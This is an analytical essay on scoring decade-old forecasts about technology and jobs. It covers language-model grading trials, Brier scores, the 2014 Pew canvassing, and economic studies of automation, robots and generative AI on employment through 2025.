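Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a motive to be lenient, and they remember what they meant as well as what they wrote. In *Sometimes you need not be right*, the futurist Jim Carroll (2025) revisited 25 predictions for 2025 that he had published in 2014. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to mark each one correct, somewhat correct, "didn't happen" or ridiculous. Carroll could still influence the results, because he chose the four grades and wrote the instructions, which didn't define "somewhat correct".

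Claude applied the grade "somewhat correct" very loosely. Carroll had predicted that by 2025 "some 30% of the typical body mass was artificially grown." Claude called this somewhat correct because the market for printing living tissue had reached $1.9 billion. It gave the same grade to the prediction that television sets would survive mainly in museums. Carroll had also written that most people in rich countries would have three or four medical devices attached to them around the clock, some of them under the skin. Claude marked this fully correct because of sales of fitness watches and similar gadgets, without checking how many each person wore.

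Claude also miscounted the grades. Its closing summary lists 24 predictions, with 4 correct, 10 somewhat correct and 8 that didn't happen. The grades beside the predictions total 25, with 5 correct, 11 somewhat correct and 7 that didn't happen. Both versions also include one ridiculous and one unknown. Of the 24 predictions with a known outcome, two-thirds were graded at least somewhat correct, but only 21% were graded correct, and several of those would not count as correct on a strict reading.

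Carroll was open about the failures, including the prediction that Apple would leave the stock market, and argued that the point of such lists is to be bold. That is reasonable for a speaker who wants to make an audience think, but it makes the grades useless as a track record. But self-grading doesn't always inflate the score, as Yegge thought that readers of Luu's review had been too generous to him.

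### Language models as graders

Language models can reduce the work of grading. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer, describes a trial at the forecasting organisation Sage. Spicer gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to list its predictions about technology, then grade each one on Arb's scale. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The models found 15, which matched 10 of Arb's, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had.

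The model's grades agreed with Arb's on seven of ten predictions, but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The model was generally harsher than Arb, and Spicer adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer, so the 70% partly reflects those adjustments. Counting the four predictions it missed, the model reproduced both the prediction and the grade for only half of Arb's list.

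The models were also inconsistent. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, and the reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17. Both models are now old, and newer ones will probably be better at finding predictions. Finding them faster saves only limited time, though, because Arb spent five of its eight weeks collecting the texts, a step Spicer didn't try to automate.

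In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, published a much larger project. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) covers the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. GPT-5.1 read each article and its comments, looked up what had happened since, and graded commenters from A+ to F. Processing the 930 threads cost about $58 and took roughly an hour. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025) presents the results, including a "hall of fame" for the commenters with the best average grades. At six cents each, grading all 1,896 answers to Pew's jobs question would cost a little over $100.

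Hindsight affects this project most. Karpathy told the model to use it, and the model knew the outcomes when it read each comment. A remark that vaguely resembles the outcome will then look prescient, and nothing stops the model from choosing whichever interpretation fits. Spicer's trial had a milder version of the problem. The model was asked to make each prediction as specific as possible, and it could have used its knowledge of the past 40 years to add details that Asimov didn't supply. Asking for the resolution rules in a separate step, before any search for outcomes, would help a little, but the model would still have the knowledge it gained in training. People should check the rules against the original text.

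Vague comments are also hard to grade. Most people on a discussion site are giving opinions, not making forecasts. Karpathy nevertheless asked for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments in every thread, and for a grade for each person rather than each claim. A commenter might therefore get an A for good sense about a product without having predicted anything. The Pew answers also mix opinion and forecast, so a model grading them would need the option to answer "cannot be scored" and a clear rule for when to use it.

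Karpathy browsed the results for a few hours and found them very interesting, but describes no comparison with human graders. Spicer's trial did include one, which is its main strength. A reasonable test for the Pew answers would be to have two people grade 200 claims, keep their grades out of the model's instructions, and check whether the model agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other. Carroll's list shows the risk of skipping such checks, because anyone who had counted the grades would have found the mistake in the total.

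### The Brier score

Points work for claims that came without probabilities. When forecasters do give probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

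Squaring the distance gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 100% scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, for a worse average of 0.30. In general, if the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same whatever the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. David Aldous writes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021) that under such scoring systems more accurate forecasters "will likely score better", though a poor forecaster can still get lucky.

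In the Pew canvassing, 48% voted yes on the jobs question. If 48% were a probability and the answer was no, the Brier score would be 0.48², or 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for a coin flip. If the answer was yes, it would be 0.52², or 0.27. We can't learn much about the experts from either score, since any forecast near 50% will score near 0.25 on a single question.

The bigger problem is that a share of votes is not a probability. If 1,000 people all think an event has a 55% chance of happening and have to vote yes or no, they all vote yes, and the vote is 100%. If the event then fails to happen, the vote scores 1, the worst possible score, although the people's beliefs would have scored 0.30. The vote share can also score better than people's beliefs would. If we treat each Pew vote as a statement of complete certainty and the answer is no, 48% of respondents score 1 and 52% score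 0, so the average person scores 0.48, about twice as bad as the group's 0.23. Both calculations use the same votes, and we can't tell from the canvassing which is closer to what people believed.

Spicer thinks it inappropriate to calculate a Brier score for texts like Asimov's. It is also inappropriate for most of the Pew answers, because a grader would have to invent the probabilities first.

### Four forecasts from the World Economic Forum

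The World Economic Forum survey has percentages and a date, but the percentages are again shares of people rather than probabilities, so the scores below only show how the calculation works. For each of the 21 events, respondents chose a time range, from "it has already happened" to more than 20 years, or never, and the Forum reported what percentage had chosen ten years or less.

Four of the events are about automation. In the strict column, each counts as having happened only if a machine does the whole job, while in the loose column it counts if a machine does at least a recognisable part.

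| Event by 2025 | Expected it | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | No: 0.75 | Yes: 0.02 |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | No: 0.61 | No: 0.61 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | No: 0.57 | Probably yes: 0.06 |
| The first AI machine on a company's board | 45.2% | No: 0.20 | Yes: 0.30 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.53 | 0.25 |

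Only the claim about cars is easy to grade, since driverless cars were far below 1% of American cars at the deadline. The Forum didn't define "robotic pharmacist", and illustrated the idea with Baxter, a factory robot. If the phrase means a machine that checks prescriptions, advises patients and needs no human pharmacist, none existed. If robots that pick and package pills are enough, the University of California, San Francisco, had them in its hospital pharmacy by 2011, four years before the survey. Switching from the first reading to the second improves the average score from 0.53 to 0.35.

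The other two events have the same weakness. AI didn't carry out 30% of audits from start to finish, but the largest accounting firms had built it into their audit software, and AI probably helped with that share. No machine had the legal duties of a company director, but a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced in 2014 that it had put an algorithm on its board. For the board event, the loose reading makes the score worse, because most respondents had doubted it would happen by 2025.

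The strict reading is probably closer to what people meant, because on average they expected the robotic pharmacist in 2021 and the AI director in 2026, which would be strange if they were thinking of things that already existed. Under the strict reading, the group did much worse than a coin flip, and a sceptic who gave each event a 10% chance would have scored 0.01. Under the loose reading, with the same facts about pharmacies and boardrooms, the group matches the coin flip and the sceptic scores 0.61.

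The World Economic Forum's *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015), the press release for the survey, gives 75% as the share who expected the robot pharmacist by 2025, but also lists it among events that more than 80% expected. Using 75% would lower the strict average to 0.49. Four events out of 21 are also too few to judge the whole survey, especially as the same optimism about automation may have influenced several of the answers.

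### Shifting the dates

A 2016 survey of AI researchers avoided some of these problems by asking for probabilities. The research group AI Impacts described 32 narrow tasks and asked how many years it would take for each to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. Patrick Levermore (2023) graded the median answers in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Because a feasible task could still take a laboratory a year to do, Levermore looked at what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

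Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, against about 9 that the researchers had expected, and calculated a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). To find out whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, he then rescored their forecasts with all the dates moved. The score was 0.26 when every task was forecast to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.27 when every task was forecast to come sooner by the same factor, according to his summary (the two figures are reversed in the main text). Shifting the dates by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later and 0.21 for sooner. So the researchers' timing was about right overall, and slightly more optimistic forecasts would have scored better than slightly more pessimistic ones.

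The method is a little crude, because Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest one stated. For example, if researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within eight, Levermore counts the forecast at five and a half years as 10%. Dividing the dates by 1.5 moves the 50% point to five years and four months, so the forecast jumps to 50%. If the task hasn't been achieved, its score goes from 0.01 to 0.25. With only 32 tasks, a few jumps like this can move the average noticeably.

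Levermore compares the researchers' score of 0.19 with 0.25 for saying 50% every time, 0.33 for guessing at random, and 0.31 for shuffling the researchers' forecasts among the tasks. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be done, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, which is a tougher baseline. The researchers did slightly better than that, so they knew something about which tasks would come first. According to Levermore, progress was faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

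Levermore made these grades alone. They describe the situation in early 2023 and count only achievements that laboratories had made public. The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. When AI Impacts asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty hit, the typical answer was ten years, but when it asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, the typical answer was 27.5%. If no AI has a hit in that time, the first answer scores 0.25 and the second 0.08.

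## Did automation displace more jobs than it created by 2025?

The question that split the respondents 48% to 52% has at least three sensible readings, and each needs different evidence.

| Reading | "Yes" is right if | Someone who seems to have meant it |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Fewer people had jobs at the end of 2025 than in early 2014 | An engineer at Dell, who expected "more unemployment" |
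| Tasks | Machines took over more work than they created for people | Joel Halpern, an engineer at Ericsson |
| Counterfactual | Fewer people had jobs than would have had them without AI and robots | Alex Halavais, a social scientist at Arizona State University |

All three appear among the "yes" answers that Pew Research Center printed. Halpern thought automation would destroy more jobs than it created, but that other technologies would "create many opportunities" over the same years, so Halpern's forecast could be correct even if total employment grew strongly. Halavais believed that machines had probably displaced more jobs than they had created by 2013, and blamed them for the slow recovery from the last recession. A count of existing jobs cannot settle that claim, because it concerns jobs that were missing.

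Hal Varian and Bob Briscoe voted on opposite sides but expected much the same thing, and neither foresaw mass unemployment. Varian, who voted "no", thought the working week would keep shrinking, which would leave the number of jobs unchanged after adjusting for population. Briscoe, who voted "yes", thought prosperous people would use the time that robots freed up to achieve more, and that this extra activity would keep blue-collar workers employed. Grading only the vote would mark one of them right and the other wrong over a difference in vocabulary, so the three readings need separate verdicts.

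### How many people had jobs

The change in headcount is easy to check. Most respondents were based in North America, so American figures are the natural test. The answer is "yes" if American employers had fewer people on their payrolls in December 2025 than in January 2014, when the canvassing closed.

| United States | January 2014 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on employers' payrolls | 137.5 million | 158.5 million |
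| Unemployment rate | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | about 76.5% | 80.7% |

Most of these figures come from two issues of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report *The Employment Situation*, one from 2014 and one from 2026. The 80.7% for people aged 25 to 54 comes from the research group Employ America, which regards this measure as the best single one of the labour market because retirement hardly affects it. Payrolls grew by 15% while the population aged 16 and over grew by 11%, so population growth alone doesn't explain the gain.

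Measuring from January 2014 makes later employment gains look larger, because the country had not fully recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. But the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 was also 0.7 percentage points higher in December 2025 than its average in 2019, when the job market was strong.

Job growth was much weaker in 2025. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of growth during 2025 from 584,000 jobs to 181,000. It also cut its estimate of total jobs that December by about a million, which is small compared with the gain of 21 million. Health care alone added about 33,000 jobs a month in 2025, more than twice the total for the whole economy, so employment in all other sectors combined fell slightly. Part of that decline came from the federal government, which shed 327,000 jobs between October 2024 and January 2026, so AI can't account for all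 of it.

Europe did even better. In the European Union, 62.5% of people aged 15 to 64 had jobs at the end of 2013, according to Trading Economics (2026), a website that republishes official statistics. By the last quarter of 2025, the figure was 71.1%, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. The EU changed its survey rules in 2021, so the two figures are slightly less comparable, but that is unlikely to explain much of a gain of more than eight percentage points.

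By headcount, the "no" voters were right and earn two points, and the "yes" voters earn none. Briscoe's vote was wrong by this measure, even though he expected unemployment much like that of 2013, which was if anything a little pessimistic.

We can learn very little about AI from this verdict. Marjory Blumenthal, a policy analyst who voted "no", pointed out that big economic shocks, such as the oil price rises of the 1970s, can dwarf the effects of technology. The pandemic did so in 2020, when American employers cut about 22 million jobs in two months and then refilled them. In Europe, older people account for a good part of the increase in employment. Eurostat's *Employment* (2025) puts the rise in the employment rate between 2015 and 2024 at more than 13 percentage points for people aged 55 to 64, and under 5 points for those aged 15 to 24. Later retirement probably contributed more to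 the rise among older people than automation did.

### Whether machines took over more work than they created

Nobody keeps a list of all the tasks in an economy, so economists estimate the balance between displaced and new work indirectly. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, estimated it from the share of each American industry's income that goes to workers. That share tends to fall when machines take over tasks, because the machines' owners collect part of what used to be wages, and to rise when an industry develops new work for people. After removing the changes that wages and the cost of equipment would explain, Acemoglu and Restrepo treated any remaining fall in an industry's share over a five-year period as displacement and any remaining rise as the effect of new tasks.

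| Period | Effect of displacement on demand for labour, per year | Effect of new tasks, per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

In the first 40 years, the effects of automation and new tasks on demand for labour almost cancelled out. In the next 30, automation reduced that demand twice as fast as new tasks increased it, for a total loss of about 10%. Employment still rose because the economy was growing and employers needed people for the remaining tasks.

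With this method, anything else that reduces workers' share of income can look like automation. For example, if a few large firms become able to charge higher prices, profits rise and workers' share falls without any machine taking over a task. The method also probably understates both automation and the creation of new work, because it shows only the difference between them when an industry does both in the same five years.

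*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, tracks the new kinds of work that have appeared in the United States. It uses the Census Bureau's index of job titles that people write on their forms, which is updated every decade, and compares editions to find when each title first appeared. About 60% of Americans at work in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

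This figure measures new work but not the jobs lost, so it is a weak basis for the reassurance people often draw from it. It would be just as high if every new job had replaced two old ones. A new title may also describe old work. The more useful part of the study compares patent texts with descriptions of what workers do and what they produce. Inventions that resembled an occupation's tasks tended to reduce employment in it, while inventions that improved what the occupation produced tended to increase employment and generate new titles. After 1980, the harmful effect of the first kind grew stronger, but the beneficial effect of the second did not.

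Both studies suggest the answer is "yes", but their data stop in 2017 and 2018, about a third of the way from the canvassing to the deadline. They also cover every kind of automation, not just the AI and robots that Pew and Elon asked about. The claim therefore cannot be scored on tasks. If the pattern of 1987 to 2017 continued until 2025, the respondents who answered "yes" were right. Displaced tasks outweighed new ones by two to one, which would have been hard to reverse in eight years.

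### Robots and the jobs that would otherwise exist

The counterfactual reading is closest to the question on the form, which was about what the machines had done rather than how many people would have jobs. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can observe 2025 without robots. A Princeton computer scientist who voted "no" anticipated this problem, writing that the new jobs would be "diffuse" and that it would be difficult to say what part robots had played in creating them.

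Economists get round this by comparing places that acquired many robots with places that acquired few. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 areas within which people commute to work, and calculated each area's exposure to industrial robots:

exposure = Σ (share of local workers in an industry × growth in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

An area's score is the sum across all industries. Areas full of car factories score high because carmakers bought more robots than anyone else. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in European industries to predict their spread in America, so that a purely American slump in one industry could not produce the result by itself. They then checked whether employment had done worse in the more exposed areas between 1990 and 2007.

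Automation had displaced more jobs than it created by 2025. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This amounts to roughly 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or some 400,000 over the period studied, in an economy with well over 100 million jobs.

Comparing areas shows only that Detroit did worse than places with few robots. It can't show the national effect, because cheaper cars benefit people everywhere and the money they save creates jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that effect with a model of trade between areas, so the 0.2 points depend partly on the model. The study also covers only industrial robots, mainly programmable arms in factories, and ends six years before the canvassing began.

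Other economists got different answers with similar data. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 rich countries and found that robots had raised productivity without significantly reducing total hours of work, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, which has far more robots per worker than the United States, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues estimated in *German Robots* (2017) that each robot had eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs had fully offset the loss.

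Studies of individual companies tend to report even more positive effects on employment, but they can mislead by leaving out jobs lost at competitors. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo examined 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The companies that bought robots added workers, but their competitors couldn't match their prices and lost so many workers that overall employment in the affected industries fell.

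Robots seem to have slightly reduced total employment in the United States and had about zero effect on it in Germany. Neither result covers the years up to 2025 or the effects of software.

### Generative AI and young workers

Generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) arrived only three years before the deadline. When the forecasts came due on 31 December 2025, two prominent studies seemed to disagree.

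*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It reported that chatbots had made almost no difference to either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others, while older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Both results can be true, because a large change among the youngest workers can have little effect on the average for all workers.

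The American study has since become more detailed and more cautious. Its data come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, using ratings from GPT-4, and divides them into five groups. It then tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

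| Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, it would have been 110% of its earlier level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19%. The 16% in the previous version is a different measure, which adjusted for how each firm was doing. On the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so most of the gap had opened before the deadline.

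There are good reasons to suspect AI. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which weakens the case that high rates caused it. Without adjustments, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. But the exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the relative fall to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, which is not clearly different from zero.

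That could mean that something else went wrong in graduate jobs. It could also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities and don't claim to have settled the matter. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that some differences between exposed and unexposed occupations were visible before ChatGPT.

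Researchers using other data have found varying results. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain from 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tucker, of the US Census Bureau, that found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in government records.

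Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the effect on total employment would be modest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. If those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, the age group would have had about 12% more jobs, which is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. The figure for the deadline is probably lower, because the gap was smaller then and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations.

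None of these studies counts the jobs that AI created, including jobs building data centres and jobs at companies that grew because AI made them more productive. The counterfactual claim therefore cannot be scored either. But the "yes" voters who foresaw a collapse in employment were wrong on any reading, because an effect that large would have shown up in total employment whatever else was going on.

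The figures for 2026 do not change any of these grades or suggest a sudden break. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The share of people aged 16 and over with a job had slipped to 59.3%, but the Bureau had planned to update its population estimates in the meantime, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

### Jobs that nobody was offered

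Paul Saffo, a forecaster who taught at Stanford, predicted in the canvassing that the largest effect would be on "jobs never created to begin with because they were born digital." He thought people should worry less about losing their current job than about the jobs they would never be offered.

This contains two claims. The first is that companies would design new work for machines from the start, so it never became anybody's job. That claim cannot be scored, because no statistical office records the vacancies a company didn't advertise. The second is that where technology reduced employment, it would do so mainly through less hiring rather than dismissals. Researchers can check this, because payroll records show who joins and who leaves.

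The evidence supports Saffo on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations, and that the gap came from hiring. Their analysis appeared after the deadline, but they cite a 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that had also found fewer people entering junior roles. Years earlier, Dauth and colleagues had found the same pattern with robots in Germany. Factory workers who already had jobs were not at greater risk of losing them, and the whole decline in manufacturing employment that they traced to robots came from fewer openings for young people.

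There is some evidence against Saffo's forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. The general state of the labour market may also make his forecast look more accurate than it was. According to Employ America, employers hired 3.2% of their workforce in December 2025, well below the 2019 monthly average, and laid off only 1.1%. When both hiring and layoffs are low, any decline in employment will come through reduced hiring, whether or not AI is involved.

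On balance, Saffo's claim about hiring earns two points, though the evidence is fairly thin. It was much more useful than a yes-or-no forecast because students and schools could use it to see where to look for the damage.

### Gartner's one job in three

The research firm Gartner made a bolder forecast at its annual conference in Orlando in October 2014. Its head of research, Peter Sondergaard, said that by 2025 a third of all jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines", according to *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025* (Barajas, 2014), published by the American broadcaster PBS. Gartner's press release (Gartner, 2014) covers the same speech but leaves out this line. It includes other forecasts, such as that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer "business process workers" and create 500% more "digital jobs". These two forecasts can't be graded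 without knowing which companies and jobs Gartner meant.

The one-in-three forecast leaves out the net effect, so payroll growth does not refute it. Sondergaard's colleague Andrea Di Maio, quoted in Reason's *Robots To Steal One-In-Three Human Jobs by 2025*, said jobs would "certainly be created" and left open how many would disappear. In theory, machines could have eliminated 46 million of the jobs Americans held in 2014 while employers created 67 million new ones.

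A fair rule would give Gartner's forecast two points if machines had taken over the work of a third of 2014's jobs by 2025, and one point for a sixth. To reach a third in 11 years, machines would have had to displace about 3.6% of the remaining work each year. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation of all kinds displaced 0.7% a year from 1987 to 2017. At that rate, the total after 11 years would be a little over 7%, less than half of the sixth needed for one point. Their estimate measures demand for labour rather than jobs and stops in 2017, but the true rate would have to be more than twice as high for the forecast to earn even one point, so the forecast was wrong and scores zero.

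Gartner explained at the time that its predictions had more to do with the changing relationship between people and machines, according to Channel Daily News (2014), which misprinted the date as 2015. That explanation allows "converted" to mean only that people now work alongside software, in which case the forecast was already true when Sondergaard made it. But he also told the audience that new digital businesses "require less labor", and nobody who heard both statements would have thought he was describing better tools.

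### Whether "history shows" was a good argument

The most common reason for voting "no" was that earlier machines had not reduced total employment. People who argued this way were right about the number of jobs, but that doesn't prove their reasoning was sound, and some versions of the argument were much better than others.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, wrote that many technologies had eliminated jobs over 200 years without causing large-scale, long-term unemployment, so that outcome "seems unlikely" this time. Rob Atkinson, who ran a technology policy institute, was far more confident, saying that automation had never led to fewer jobs "and never will". Brad Templeton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought new jobs would outpace the losses because "it always has", but admitted that the reason was uncertain. These and similar answers appear in the Pew Research Center report's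 chapter on the "no" voters.

The argument was sound as a forecast of the total number of jobs. Measured by yearly averages, no 12-year period since the Second World War has ended with fewer jobs on American payrolls than it began with. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have voted "no" by extending that trend. The "no" voters therefore did no better than this baseline, and their forecast would also have been right if AI research had stopped in 2014.

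The argument from past job growth was weaker as an argument about technology. Payrolls grew in those decades partly because the population grew and because governments and central banks fought recessions, so rising employment doesn't show that machines create as many jobs as they destroy. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks kept up with displacement until about 1987 and then fell behind. If so, the balance that the "no" voters relied on had ended about 25 years before they wrote, though nobody had published that estimate yet.

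Atkinson's proposed mechanism was that automation lowers prices, lower prices increase demand, and demand creates jobs. This works only if demand rises enough. Suppose a machine reduces the labour needed for each unit of a product by 20%. If customers respond to the lower price by buying 10% more, employment in that industry falls to 0.8 × 1.1, or 88% of its old level. If they buy 40% more, it rises to 112%. When demand rises too little, customers may spend what they save on other things, which can create jobs elsewhere and usually has. But the mechanism doesn't show that automation "never will" lead to fewer jobs.

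The timescale was also a problem, because Haigh was writing about the long term and 12 years is not very long. One "no" voter, a law professor at Georgetown, said that every substantial breakthrough had been followed by a short-term drop in demand for labour and then by strong growth. If so, the date Pew and Elon chose might easily have fallen during a drop.

Bob Ubell, whose answer Pew printed in the same chapter, thought that history "can go either way". He wrote that new technology had created vast industries in some periods and put millions of people out of work in others, and concluded that it was "far too soon to tell". His reading of the past was better than Atkinson's, but it did not help predict how many people would have jobs.

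## Predictions about particular occupations, pay and working hours

Many respondents named the jobs they expected machines to take. These claims are easier to check than the vote on total employment because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly counts the people in about 830 occupations. Some respondents, including Stowe Boyd, relied on an Oxford University study published two months before the form opened.

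### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many American jobs computers might be able to take over. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. The database had usable data on 702 occupations, which accounted for about 138 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each occupation's task descriptions and gave it a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do every task, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

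They then picked nine O\*NET ratings for things they thought computers would find difficult. Three were about physical work, such as finger dexterity and working in cramped spaces, two were about creativity, and four were about dealing with people, such as negotiation. A statistical program learned from the 70 examples how the ratings related to the labels. It gave every occupation a score, f, and converted it into a probability:

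P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of American jobs, medium-risk occupations for 19%, and low-risk occupations for 33%.

To test the program, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them in the right order about nine times out of ten. The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so the test suggests that those judgements were consistent, but they could all have been too optimistic about robots.

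The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as highly likely to be automatable, not the share of jobs they expected to disappear. It includes everyone who works in an occupation with a probability of 71%, for example. They wrote that these jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and the possibility that people would keep their jobs but do different tasks.

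The study's main result, the 47% figure, cannot be scored. It is a claim about what machines could do by a vague date, somewhere between 2023 and 2033, and nobody has checked what they could do in all 702 occupations in 2025. Readers who took the figure as a forecast of job losses had some reason to, because the study also describes high-risk occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

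### What happened to the high-risk jobs

The ranking of occupations might still be useful even if the 47% can't be scored. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez tested a similar ranking for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?* (2021). Between 2012 and 2019, employment in 21 countries grew by 18% in the occupations at lowest risk and by 6% in those at highest risk.

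Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's own risk ratings, which classed far fewer jobs as high-risk than Frey and Osborne did. The OECD's researchers looked at individual workers' tasks because people with the same job title often do quite different work. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used this approach to estimate that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics was more dismissive in *Growth Trends for Selected Occupations Considered at Risk from Automation* (2022). He listed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Combined employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total employment. The Bureau had projected 7.8%, but it was badly wrong about some individual occupations. For example, it expected 17% more surgeons and later counted 30% fewer.

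Handel also compared the 47% with past declines. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs each decade loses 44% of them over 20 years, because 0.75 × 0.75 leaves 56%. Only 9% of American jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank this fast over the next two decades. This is a useful answer to people who expect half of all jobs to vanish, but Handel unfairly calls Frey and Osborne's result a "forecast of a 47-percent decline". The data stop in 2019, before ChatGPT. For later years Handel relies on the Bureau's own projections, which Frey and Osborne had already criticised for assuming that technology would progress at its normal pace.

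Telemarketing shows that an occupation at high risk of automation can shrink for other reasons. Frey and Osborne rated it one of the easiest jobs to automate. American employers had about 486,000 telemarketers in 1999 and 164,000 in 2018, and Wagedex, a website that republishes official pay data, now lists 58,430. The Bureau's researchers attribute most of the decline up to 2018 to "do not call" registers and caller ID.

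Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro (2025), in *AI Exposure Predicts Unemployment Risk*, compared several rankings of this kind with American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020. No single ranking predicted which occupations would have more unemployment, but a combination of them did much better.

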